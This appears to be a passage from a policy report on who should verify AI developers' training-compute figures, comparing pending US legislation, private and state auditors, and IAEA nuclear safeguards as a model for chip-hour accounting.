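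Illinois has gone further with SB 315, under which annual audits begin in 2028. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, groups it with the frontier safety laws of California and New York, so its audits presumably also concern safety practices rather than compute.

### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would set different duties for two groups of companies and require outside audits of the biggest developers of models above 10^26 operations.

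Each year, a "large" developer would have to hire a third party to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. A developer is large if, over three years, it has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The developer would choose the auditor and could pay it, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. The fee could not depend on the result, which would prevent a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor would still have an interest in being hired again the next year.

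A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. Besides undergoing the yearly audit, it would have to choose and retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, as well as whether the developer followed them. It would report to the developer and the department simultaneously at least every six months, so that the developer couldn't suppress a bad report. The provisions on IVOs don't specify who pays, but the developer presumably would, since it retains the firm.

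The bill would also entitle the department to see the IVO's unredacted reports and supporting material on request. It would exempt these from freedom-of-information requests, which would protect them from competitors and journalists. But a developer that chose private auditing to keep its secrets from the state would get much less protection than it hoped for.

Whether the bill applies depends on compute, but its audit provisions don't require auditors to check it. Developers wouldn't have to declare a figure either. Their registration statements would cover names, addresses, owners and contacts, and their public reports on each model would cover things like its release date, intended uses and risk assessments. A company that put its training compute at 9 × 10^25 would treat itself as outside the law and not hire an auditor.

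The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that it draws on the expertise, capacity and competitive incentives of private specialists while leaving the licensing criteria to the government. OpenAI supports compulsory third-party audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A critic at Amuse on X warns that developers could face long queues if only a few firms qualify. The sponsors anticipated that problem, and the bill would require Congress's audit office to report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

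The bill's prospects are uncertain. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By late November Trahan was rewriting it. The July text would stop states from imposing new audit duties, but her version would let stricter state laws survive, according to a summary she released on 19 November. The full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, and that her version adds audits of AI systems that help build new models. Like Gottheimer's bill, H.R. 9925 will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. None of the three speakers at the December event that Keith covered expected a comprehensive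 federal law within a year.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of control: safeguards during training and deployment, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and a committee of the company's board that oversees the results. The National Law Review notes that the accord is voluntary and carries no penalties.

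The company would find its own auditor, since the accord gives the government no role in choosing or approving one. The accord also sets no rules for auditors' qualifications or independence, and it doesn't require companies to publish the results. It doesn't specify who pays, though a company that picks its own auditor would ordinarily pay. The auditor's task is to assess whether safety controls work, so it doesn't include checking compute figures. The accord suggests that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. If Congress did so, it could add a check on compute and rules for choosing the auditor.

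### Freedman, Scholl and the incentives of auditors

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argued in the online publication Transformer that IVOs could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Officials would still set the standards and decide how to respond when a developer failed to meet them, but an IVO would produce the findings. A government that wanted to protect a favoured company would then have to explain away an outside firm's compute figure.

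Scholl, replying in the same publication, calls this insulation fanciful. He writes that vaccines are safe, but that the facts haven't protected them from politics. The FRONTIER Act partly supports his view, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who licenses IVOs and can revoke their licences. An administration that disliked an auditor's findings could use that power to put pressure on the auditor.

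Scholl's main objection, however, is that auditors competing for developers' business will do the minimum the government requires and otherwise try to be fast and cheap. He cites the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, lost business to more compliant rivals if they refused a bank the rating it wanted. He also does not expect penalties to help much. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. Clients did abandon Arthur Andersen after the collapse of Enron, which it had audited, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain.

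In many industries, customers want strict audits. People who buy a building, for example, want it to meet the fire code. Scholl suspects that some buyers of AI would prefer a lightly audited product with more features, because they don't bear all the risks. His argument is even stronger for compute, because a customer has almost no reason to care whether a model took 9 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Only the regulator would demand a strict audit.

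Freedman's answer is that an IVO would lose its licence to operate if its work proved unreliable. In Fathom (2026), a statement welcoming the FRONTIER Act, he says that the government needs "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Whether the threat of losing a licence would outweigh the wish to keep a client depends on how often regulators discover bad audits and how willing they are to act on them.

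Most of this dispute is empirical. Evidence could show whether developers move to lenient auditors, whether the threat of losing a licence deters leniency, whether AI buyers value strict audits, whether competition improves methods, and whether people trust a private finding more than an official one. For now both men argue from other industries, since California isn't due to publish its criteria for IVOs until May 2027 and the federal scheme isn't law. Scholl's examples show that paid checkers can fail badly, but not how often they do, so they don't support his conclusion that a market in auditing will never be sensible where safety is the main goal. The rest of the dispute concerns values, including how much leniency to accept in return for faster audits and how much control elected officials should keep over the findings.

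Scholl also considers assigning auditors at random, which would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. He rejects it as a fix for Fathom's plan because it would destroy the competition that is meant to improve auditors' methods. That rejection seems premature, at least for compute. A regulator could assign cases at random, have someone else re-measure a few, and give more work to the firms whose figures held up. The firms would then compete on accuracy instead of on pleasing clients. This would be much harder for safety audits, where a mistake may not show until a model does serious harm.

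## The case for dividing the work between state and private auditors

A regulator could share compute audits with private firms by assigning the audits to them and re-measuring a few of the results. Some researchers think governments should plan for such sharing from the start, instead of choosing one kind of checker for everything. Compute verification involves several tasks with different requirements. Adding up chip-hours takes little more than arithmetic and a genuine invoice, while finding a hidden data centre takes legal powers that no private firm has.

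### Nine auditing regimes compared

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues make the fullest argument for dividing the work in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), which compares nine auditing regimes from other industries and considers what the pattern implies for AI. Eight are American: certification of civil aircraft, authorisation of radio devices, approval of medical software, audits of public companies' accounts, risk monitoring of financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, at government contractors and in the power grid. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

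They rated each regime high, medium or low on seven factors, using a rough measure for each:

| Factor | Measure |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risks | Length of the international technical standards, and the share still in draft |
| Potential harm to third parties | Ratings in the UK's National Risk Register |
| Public attention | Google News results over five years |
| Market size and concentration | The Herfindahl index, which sums the squares of firms' market shares |
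| Cost of verification | How invasive the audit procedure is |
| Sensitivity of the information | Government classification of the documents |
| Rarity of the skills | Market salaries |

Cybersecurity at nuclear plants rates high on potential harm, because the risk is listed as "catastrophic" in the register, and on sensitivity, because the documents are restricted. It also rates high on market concentration, with a Herfindahl index of 1,500, roughly what six or seven equal-sized firms would produce. It rates medium on skills, because an analyst earns about $122,000.

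The researchers then looked at how much public bodies took part in writing audit methods, collecting and judging evidence, and checking the auditors. Public bodies tended to do more where risks, verification costs and sensitivity were high and where a few firms dominated the market. At nuclear plants, public bodies judge the evidence themselves and collect it with the plants' staff. For radio devices and company accounts, private parties do most of these tasks. There are far more devices and companies to check, the potential harm is relatively low, and auditors can verify claims without extensive trials.

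### Three steps for choosing an auditor

Stein and colleagues drew a three-step procedure from this pattern. First, a government asks how critical the audit is, which depends on how great and how uncertain the risk is, the cost of verification and the sensitivity of the information. Auditors chosen by the developer are acceptable only if the risks are well understood and the test procedure is standardised. Second, the government asks who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Private firms have the advantage when there are many audits and they need no sensitive information. Third, the government picks the type of auditor whose strengths match those needs.

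The candidates for verifying compute claims include public bodies, experts whom a public body appoints, firms that the developer selects, and the developer's own staff. Public bodies have legal mandates and face public scrutiny, but they can't expand quickly. Firms that the developer selects can, but they depend on the developer for fees. Appointed experts, such as those the European Commission may use, fall somewhere between these two.

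For advanced AI, the researchers recommend that public bodies take a direct part in model tests that concern critical risks and require access to a model's inner workings or other sensitive material. They would leave audits of company governance, most security audits and standard benchmark tests to private firms. The state would accredit those firms and punish poor work.

The division can change over time. In aviation, medical software and several kinds of cybersecurity, public bodies learned enough from continued access to write standard guidelines, and private auditors later took over some of the work. A government could likewise read training logs itself for a few years, then license private firms to do it once the procedure is settled.

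### How far the comparison can be trusted

The study describes who does the auditing but doesn't measure how well the audits work. It assumes, following a theory from institutional economics, that a regime works when the auditor's traits fit the task, and it acknowledges that it hasn't shown cause and effect. This is a serious gap in the argument for copying the pattern. For example, one of the nine regimes is risk monitoring of financial securities, where the credit-rating agencies performed terribly before 2008. Their role in that regime is hardly a reason to give similar work to similar firms.

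Nine cases are also too few to separate the effects of seven factors, and some of the measures are crude. Salary, for example, may reflect location and working conditions as much as rare skill. The researchers are also inconsistent about what makes an audit critical. A note under their list of factors includes public attention and market concentration, but the first of their three steps omits both. They found no major differences between the American regimes and British and European ones, though that may only be because regulators copied one another.

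The three steps are best treated as a list of sensible questions. To answer them, anyone who wants a public inspector for a task has to explain which feature of the task requires one.

### Five tasks in a compute check

Stein and colleagues mention audits of computing resources as an emerging field but don't rate them. The ratings below apply their questions to five tasks and are based on the evidence each task requires.

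| Task | Standard procedure? | Sensitivity | Number of checks | Auditor the steps favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing documents | Largely: two formulas and written counting rules | Moderate to high | Many | Private firms under public rules |
| Obtaining cloud records | Yes | Moderate | Many | A public body to collect them; either to analyse them |
| Counting chips on site | Largely | High | Many, if auditors repeat the count | Depends on how the state regards the site |
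| Reading training logs | No | High | Few, if limited to claims near a threshold | A public body or its appointed experts, with some doubt |
| Searching for undeclared runs | No | Varies | Continuous | A public body |

Independence does little to help an auditor detect false documents, because a consistent set would fool an honest official as easily as a lenient auditor. It matters more when the documents are accurate but the counting rules are open to interpretation. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP and excludes another 1.5 × 10^24 that it used to generate synthetic data. Including that compute brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25, just over the European threshold. An auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to accept the exclusion. Officials should therefore decide such questions and publish the answers, while private firms do the routine recalculation.

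A private auditor can analyse cloud records as well as an official can, but may not get the same ones. An auditor working for one developer sees only the accounts that the developer discloses. Suppose the developer rented 4 million H100-hours from each of two cloud providers. At 40% utilisation, each account represents about 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total is 1.14 × 10^25. An auditor who knew of only one account would find nothing wrong. A public body with power over cloud providers could ask all of them about the same customer, then pass the records to a private firm for analysis if the law allowed it. Where officials lack that power, as they may in the EU, the practical route is to get the developer's consent, which works only for the accounts it discloses.

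Counting chips takes little judgement, and someone else can repeat the count. A state can therefore let private auditors do it and test them with a back-check, a second, independent measurement of a sample of cases. If an auditor reports 16,000 chips in a building and officials find 24,000 a week later, the auditor would have to explain the difference.

Deciding who may enter the building is harder, since visitors may see its security arrangements and other customers' equipment. The three steps can't settle whether large data centres should be regarded as national security sites or as ordinary commercial property. A government that takes the first view will want officials, or private auditors with security clearances, to do the count, while one that takes the second can leave it to accredited firms.

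Training logs matter most for compute claims near a threshold. Few people have the skills to read them, and there is no standard procedure. A public body or its appointed experts may therefore be better placed to review them.

Stein and colleagues measure sensitivity by government classification, which may understate the risk of leaked training logs. Most logs contain commercial secrets that no government has classified, so by that measure they aren't very sensitive and a private firm might be suitable to audit them. But if a rival state could use the logs to copy an advanced training method, a leak could harm the public as well as the developer. A government has to decide how likely that is before it can use the three steps here. It could reasonably let private auditors read the logs for a claim far below the threshold and appoint its own experts for a claim just under it.

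Only a public body has the legal powers to lead the search for undeclared runs, but private firms can analyse satellite images or electricity data as contractors. The state would pay them, so they would not depend on fees from the developers they were looking for.

### California's November recommendations

On 18 November 2026 California released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations that Governor Newsom had requested in September. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who helped devise regulatory markets. None of its proposals would take effect unless the legislature passed it.

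The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). That would go well beyond the two bills Newsom signed in September, which don't require developers to have an audit.

Private verification organisations would carry out the tests under a state licence. The state could revoke the licence if an organisation lost its independence or technical expertise, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying Turkey's Anadolu Agency, adds that these organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted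 findings.

Stein and colleagues recommend a different division. They want public bodies directly involved in the most sensitive model tests, while California's proposals rely on private organisations to test for catastrophic risks. The difference would be smaller if officials assigned evaluations to auditors, which the proposals more tentatively recommend that the state consider. Economists have tried this with pollution auditors in India. Auditors assigned this way would be much closer to publicly appointed experts than to firms chosen by the developer. Developers would apparently still pay them, since the proposals include a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors.

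Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Having officials assign auditors would reduce that pressure.

One proposal would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, CalMatters reported. This would be a new figure, distinct from training compute, and could include the computing power used by AI systems that write code, run experiments or analyse results. The formula based on parameters and training tokens doesn't cover this work, and a cloud invoice wouldn't separate it from other uses. An auditor would need records of individual jobs and a rule for mixed cases, such as an engineer who uses an AI system to write half of a training program.

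Neither the governor's announcement nor the CalMatters article names anyone to check that figure. The requirement for independent safety testing might not cover this check, because a model can pass every safety test while its developer misreports how it used its chips. If legislators adopt the disclosure duty, they will need to assign the check separately.

Legislators could propose bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models. He didn't mention licensed auditors in that promise, so their prospects are harder to judge.

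### Carnegie's "trust but verify"

Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, as a guide to carrying out California's 2025 frontier AI law. It appeared eight days before the state's recommendations. Under the law, companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies are responsible for verifying the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* argues that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" for this to work.

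Ziosi and colleagues argue that the initial trust is justified because companies hold much of the technical expertise and rigid rules could soon become outdated. These are good reasons to let developers choose their safety practices, but much weaker reasons to trust a compute figure, because the state can write the counting rules itself.

The paper lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California must make at the start. If the law uses a compute threshold, the answer depends partly on figures that someone has to check before the rest of the system can operate. This favours a small public role early on, even in a regime that later relies mostly on private auditors. Officials could at least identify the companies with enough chips to cross the threshold and ask any of them that claim to be below it to explain why.

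### Gaps, blame and extra copies of secrets

Dividing the work can leave a gap even when both checkers are competent. Suppose a private auditor correctly confirms that a declared training run used 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer also used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train the same model further on another cluster, but left that stage out of its documents. Officials searching for undeclared runs look only for those above 10^25 FLOP, so they ignore this one. The auditor and the officials have both done what the law asked, but neither has noticed that the model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

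Defenders of shared work can reply that the law should assign responsibility for chips as well as for runs. A private auditor would have to account for all the chip-hours available to the developer during the period and report any it couldn't explain, which officials would then investigate. This would close the gap only for chips the auditor knew about. It would also make each audit larger and show the auditor projects unrelated to the model.

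Blame can also become hard to assign. If a certified figure turns out to be false, the private firm may say that officials gave it incomplete cloud records, while officials may say that they relied on a licensed expert. One body should therefore be responsible for the final figure, and there should be a record of who collected each piece of evidence. Stein and colleagues helpfully separate collecting evidence from assessing it, but they also suggest that officials, appointed experts and senior company representatives could form a single team for sensitive model tests. In a compute check, that would put the developer's employees among the people judging its figure. Those employees should explain the logs when asked but take no part in reaching the conclusion.

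Using both state and private auditors adds little if they all come from the same small group of people. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped write *Trust but Verify* while at Carnegie. He is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and welcomed California's recommendations on the company's behalf. Michael Chen, who also helped write the paper, has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which the state consulted on those recommendations. Neither move was improper, but they show how readily people in this field move between research, companies and government. A shared approach would therefore need conflict-of-interest rules for officials as well as private auditors.

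Developers are likely to object most strongly that dividing the work puts their secrets at risk. If a private firm and a public body both hold a developer's training logs, the logs can be stolen or carelessly leaked from either place. Defenders can answer that the public body rarely needs its own copy. The private firm can send it the full findings and calculations while the logs stay on the developer's premises, where officials read them only during a back-check.

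Dividing the work limits how much evidence officials see, but they still need to see some of it to check whether an auditor is honest. Suppose private firms carry out 40 audits a year, and officials back-check four of them at random. If one of the 40 reports is false each year, and a back-check always exposes a false report, officials have a 10% chance of catching one in any year and about 41% over five years. Back-checking 12 audits a year would raise the five-year chance to about 83%, but officials would have to read three times as many sets of logs.

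## How nuclear safeguards inspectors verify what states declare

For decades, nuclear inspections have worked roughly like a back-check, in which someone else does the counting and inspectors re-measure a sample. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based organisation with 180 member states, runs the system. States without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to acquire them and let the agency check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium from their power stations and laboratories to make bombs. The agency's accounting, inspection and monitoring for this purpose are called safeguards. Supporters of government compute inspectors can point to safeguards as their main working example of public inspection.

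### From the plant operator to the agency

The plant operator does most of the measuring. A fuel factory, for example, weighs and analyses each drum of uranium powder that arrives and records each fuel assembly that leaves. The operator sends its figures to a national authority, which runs the state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material. That authority sets the measurement rules, checks the operators' figures and reports to the IAEA. Euratom does this work across the European Union, and Argentina and Brazil share a joint agency.

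The IAEA deals with the state, which is accountable for an operator's false figures, so a weak national authority makes the agency's job harder. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists strengthening these authorities among the 17 tasks for which the agency most needs outside support.

The state submits the plant's design before any nuclear material arrives, and inspectors visit to confirm that the builders followed it. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, calls this step design information verification. Inspectors then know where material can enter, leave or collect. Madden points out in *Viewpoint* that operators can help by planning for inspection early. Making room for a camera is much easier while the plant is being designed than after it is built.

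### The material balance

About once a year the operator measures everything in the plant and compares the result with its books. The difference is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a factory starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If it finds 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

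A 3 kg gap can arise without theft, because scales are imperfect, laboratory samples vary and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. If each of the four figures has a standard error of 1 kg, and the errors are independent, the balance has a standard error of 2 kg (the square root of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1). A factory where nothing was stolen would then have a gap of at least 3 kg, in either direction, about one year in seven. A gap of 10 kg would be five standard errors, and the operator would have to explain it.

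The agency judges how much a gap matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which it can't rule out that a state could build a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, according to its report on Iran (IAEA, 2025).

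This method is less effective at very large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the balance has a standard error of 1%, that error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A thief could take enough for a bomb without producing a suspicious gap. More frequent balances help, but the agency also needs evidence from outside the accounts.

### Measurements, seals and cameras

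An operator who has diverted material can report a false closing stock that makes the books balance. Inspectors therefore choose containers at random, weigh them, measure their radiation and send some samples to a laboratory. If 10 of 200 containers are dummies and inspectors test 30, they have about an 81% chance of picking at least one dummy. An operator who removes a little from every container is harder to catch, because instruments must detect small differences. The IAEA still wants a better device for detecting when spent fuel is missing some of its material.

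Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened a container since the last measurement, so inspectors needn't measure its contents again. Video cameras are used in places such as spent fuel stores, according to NTI. Inspectors call the resulting unbroken record of where the material has been "continuity of knowledge". In 2023 the IAEA had 1,376 cameras at nuclear facilities and received data remotely from 165 sites.

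The agency then reports a finding for each state. For 2023, it concluded that *all* nuclear material in 74 states remained in peaceful activities. In 107 others, it concluded only that *declared* material did, because it lacked the evidence to rule out undeclared material. A certificate for a declared training run would need equally careful wording.

### Inspectors and money

The IAEA reports that it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. It had 848 safeguards staff in 2023, but many of them were not inspectors. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* puts the number of inspectors at 350, but this may be approximate because the article's figure for the IAEA's budget doesn't match the agency's own.

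The IAEA allotted €171.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026, 39% of its operational regular budget (*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025). Member states refused even an adjustment for inflation, leaving the overall budget 3.8% below the agency's proposal. Voluntary contributions can't easily make up the difference. The agency doesn't use them for inspectors' salaries, so the regular budget limits how many inspectors it can employ, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter.

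The agency's workload is growing. Findlay (2025), in *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy “Boom”*, expects the greatest strain to come from states without nuclear weapons that are building their first reactors, and from new reactor types that need new accounting methods. He also doubts that nuclear power will expand as fast as governments have promised, and slower growth would give the agency time to prepare. A compute inspectorate would have far fewer sites to visit but probably less time to prepare, because data centres are built much faster than nuclear plants.

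Because the agency is publicly funded, it doesn't depend on fees from plant operators, but it still depends on the states it inspects. In March 2026 the US State Department was pressing the agency to re-examine the pay of inspectors and other staff, according to Defense One (2026). Findlay mentions, as one option, a fund into which states planning their first reactors would pay in advance for safeguards. AI developers could pay into a similar fund for compute inspections. If the law fixed each developer's share, no developer could withhold its fee to punish an unwelcome finding.

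### North Korea's declaration of 1992

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In May the government declared its nuclear material, including about 90 grams of plutonium. It said it had separated this plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces in the laboratory where North Korea had separated the plutonium. Plutonium contains an isotope that decays into americium at a known rate, so the ratio between the two shows when someone last purified it. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium also didn't match the waste, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared.

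In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two sites that it believed held more waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and referred the matter to the UN Security Council.

The inspectors exposed a false declaration within a year of receiving it, but they could not establish how much plutonium was missing because that required access that North Korea refused. They also could not make North Korea comply, and it tested a nuclear device in 2006.

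### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

In Iraq the agency missed a large secret effort to enrich uranium for weapons. Through the 1980s its inspectors visited the declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and accounted for the declared fuel. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in April 1991, and within months they uncovered the enrichment effort. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the agency's inspectors had not been visiting.

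The secret programme was outside the accounts, so more accurate scales would not have helped. The agency began to use some remedies, such as environmental sampling, under its existing authority. Others needed new legal authority, and in May 1997 the board approved a model agreement to provide it, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol reports on more of its nuclear activity, including uranium mining, research, and imports and exports of equipment. Inspectors also gain "complementary access", a right to visit places beyond the declared facilities.

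States can decline the protocol. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force but only 144 had additional protocols, according to IAEA (2025). The agency vouches for all of a state's nuclear material only if the state has the protocol in force and a wider evaluation has found no sign of undeclared material. Many states that have accepted the protocol still receive the narrower finding, because the agency has not finished that evaluation.

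The agency also asks states to report a new facility as soon as they decide to build it. Iran stopped doing so. In June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the board that this had significantly reduced the agency's ability to verify that Iran's programme was peaceful, according to an IAEA transcript. An equivalent rule for compute would require companies to register large data centres before construction and report large purchases of chips. Without such requirements, inspectors could confirm that the records of every declared data centre add up and still miss a hidden AI programme, the equivalent of Iraq's nuclear one.

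### A balance of chip-hours

The nuclear formula works almost unchanged for chips. An inspector takes the initial number of chips in a data centre, adds deliveries, subtracts removals and compares the result with a new count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that inspectors could start this immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to show that none leave. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and developers may learn to spread one training run across many sites.

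A count of chips doesn't show what the chips did. For that, an inspector needs a second balance:

unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − chip-hours in verified jobs − verified idle time

Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. A verifier tests the register, for instance by re-running parts of some jobs in a separate data centre that both sides trust. The operator then tries to show that the chip-hours still unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden training run, so the verifier doesn't have to find out what they were used for.

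Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and the inspector examines 90 days:

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 216 million chip-hours

The operator explains 97% of them, which leaves 6.48 million. If each chip has a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, slightly above that of an H100, and runs at 40% utilisation, the missing hours could have supplied:

6.48 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP

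That is just under the European threshold of 10^25. Even if the data centre lost those hours to crashes and faulty logging, the inspector would have little margin. At 45% utilisation, the same hours would be enough to cross the threshold.

A cautious inspector would assume full utilisation, at which about 2.8 million chip-hours are enough for 10^25 FLOP. That amount can serve as a "significant quantity" of compute. It is 1.3% of the available hours in this example, so the operator would have to explain the other 98.7%. At a data centre with a million chips, the operator would have to explain about 99.87%. Compute accounting thus has the same difficulty as plutonium accounting at a very large plant, where a small percentage error hides a large absolute amount.

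California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is far easier to verify. Even at perfect efficiency, the missing 3% could provide only 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold. But a developer with four such data centres could have up to 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained, so inspectors would have to add up the gaps across the whole company before declaring any of them harmless.

Timing is also tighter than in nuclear work. With all its chips on one job at 40% utilisation, this data centre would pass 10^25 FLOP in less than three days. An inspector who came once a month and saw only what was running that day could easily miss the run, so the register has to be kept continuously between visits.

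### Where the error lies in compute

An inspector can count chips exactly and measure time accurately, so the number of available chip-hours is much more certain than the amount of plutonium in a plant. The uncertainty is in how much work the chips did each hour.

A dishonest developer could exploit that. Suppose it declares a job that took 60 million chip-hours at 30% utilisation, but it actually ran the chips at 45%, finished the job in 40 million chip-hours and used the other 20 million for a secret run. The register would show no missing time, and re-running the declared job would confirm that the job was real. At 45% utilisation, the secret run could reach 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the European threshold.

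Baker and colleagues propose to catch this with sensors such as power meters, which would give an independent estimate of how much computing the chips did. Inspectors could compare that estimate with the sum of the declared jobs. They would also need to know the best utilisation a developer could achieve on each job, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Someone has to calculate it for each new type of chip and model, so a compute inspectorate would need engineers as well as people to do the counting.

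Scher and Thiergart describe a measure that would work much like a seal. An operator could connect 128 chips to one another with fast links but give the group only a slow link to the outside. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions, which requires sending little data, but they couldn't efficiently take part in a large training run spread over thousands of chips. Inspectors who checked the cables could then leave those chips out of the second balance without reading any logs. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, but they warn that the great majority of the methods they review need years of research.

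### Finished computation leaves no material

In 1992 inspectors in North Korea could learn what had happened in a laboratory in 1989 because the plutonium and the waste still existed. An inspector who entered a data centre three years after a training run would find the same chips regardless of what the chips had computed. Evidence of the run might survive in logs, electricity records or saved versions of the model, but the developer controls most of these and can alter or delete them.

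Inspectors therefore have to account for compute as it is used. Nuclear inspectors who lose track of a stock of uranium can measure it again if they find it, but compute inspectors can't examine a data center and learn how its chips were used during a month whose records are lost. The best substitutes are records that the developer doesn't control, such as those of its electricity supplier or cloud provider.

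An AI model is also harder to contain than plutonium. Someone who diverts plutonium has to move it past cameras and radiation detectors, while a developer can send a copy of a model through a cable and leave the original in place. Seals and cameras can still show that the chips haven't moved, but they can't show whether a model has been copied elsewhere.

### Checking states and checking firms

IAEA inspectors check governments, which can refuse to let them into the country. A government that inspects an AI company has police, courts and fines, and can force its way into a domestic data centre if the law permits. In that respect, domestic compute inspection should be easier than nuclear safeguards.

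The difference also weakens safeguards as an argument against private auditors. States created a public agency partly because no state would trust its rival to do the inspecting. A government checking a company within its own borders doesn't have that problem. It needs an honest and competent count, which its own staff or an accredited firm it supervises could provide. Nuclear operators measure their own material, and this works because inspectors re-measure a sample and the operators don't pay the inspectors. Lawmakers could apply both rules to private auditors.

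Safeguards are more relevant to an international agreement on AI, but their record has a large gap in states with nuclear weapons, where Findlay notes that the IAEA has less responsibility. For 2023, the agency drew conclusions about only selected facilities in the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. These include the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based. Neither has ever accepted the full IAEA inspection that an agreement on compute might require.

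### Iran and the limits of consent

Even where the agency has full legal rights, it needs the state to honour them. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons, according to IAEA (2026). Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in late August. By November they had inspected many of the facilities unaffected by the attacks, according to IAEA (2025), but they had not regained full access.

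A second war began on 28 February 2026, and all field inspections stopped. In June, Grossi told the board that the agency had since carried out one routine inspection at Bushehr and none elsewhere (IAEA, 2026). He also said that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the material at the bombed sites. In September, the board referred Iran to the Security Council.

The missing stock includes about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to verify the stock for some 17 months. In its report that month, the agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

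War explains part of the gap, since no agency would send inspectors into buildings under attack. But Iran has also refused access as a bargaining tool. In November its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Accusations that inspectors spy make such refusals easier to defend at home.

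A domestic compute inspector would face the same obstacle when a developer trained its models abroad, because officials can't enter a data centre in another country without that country's consent.

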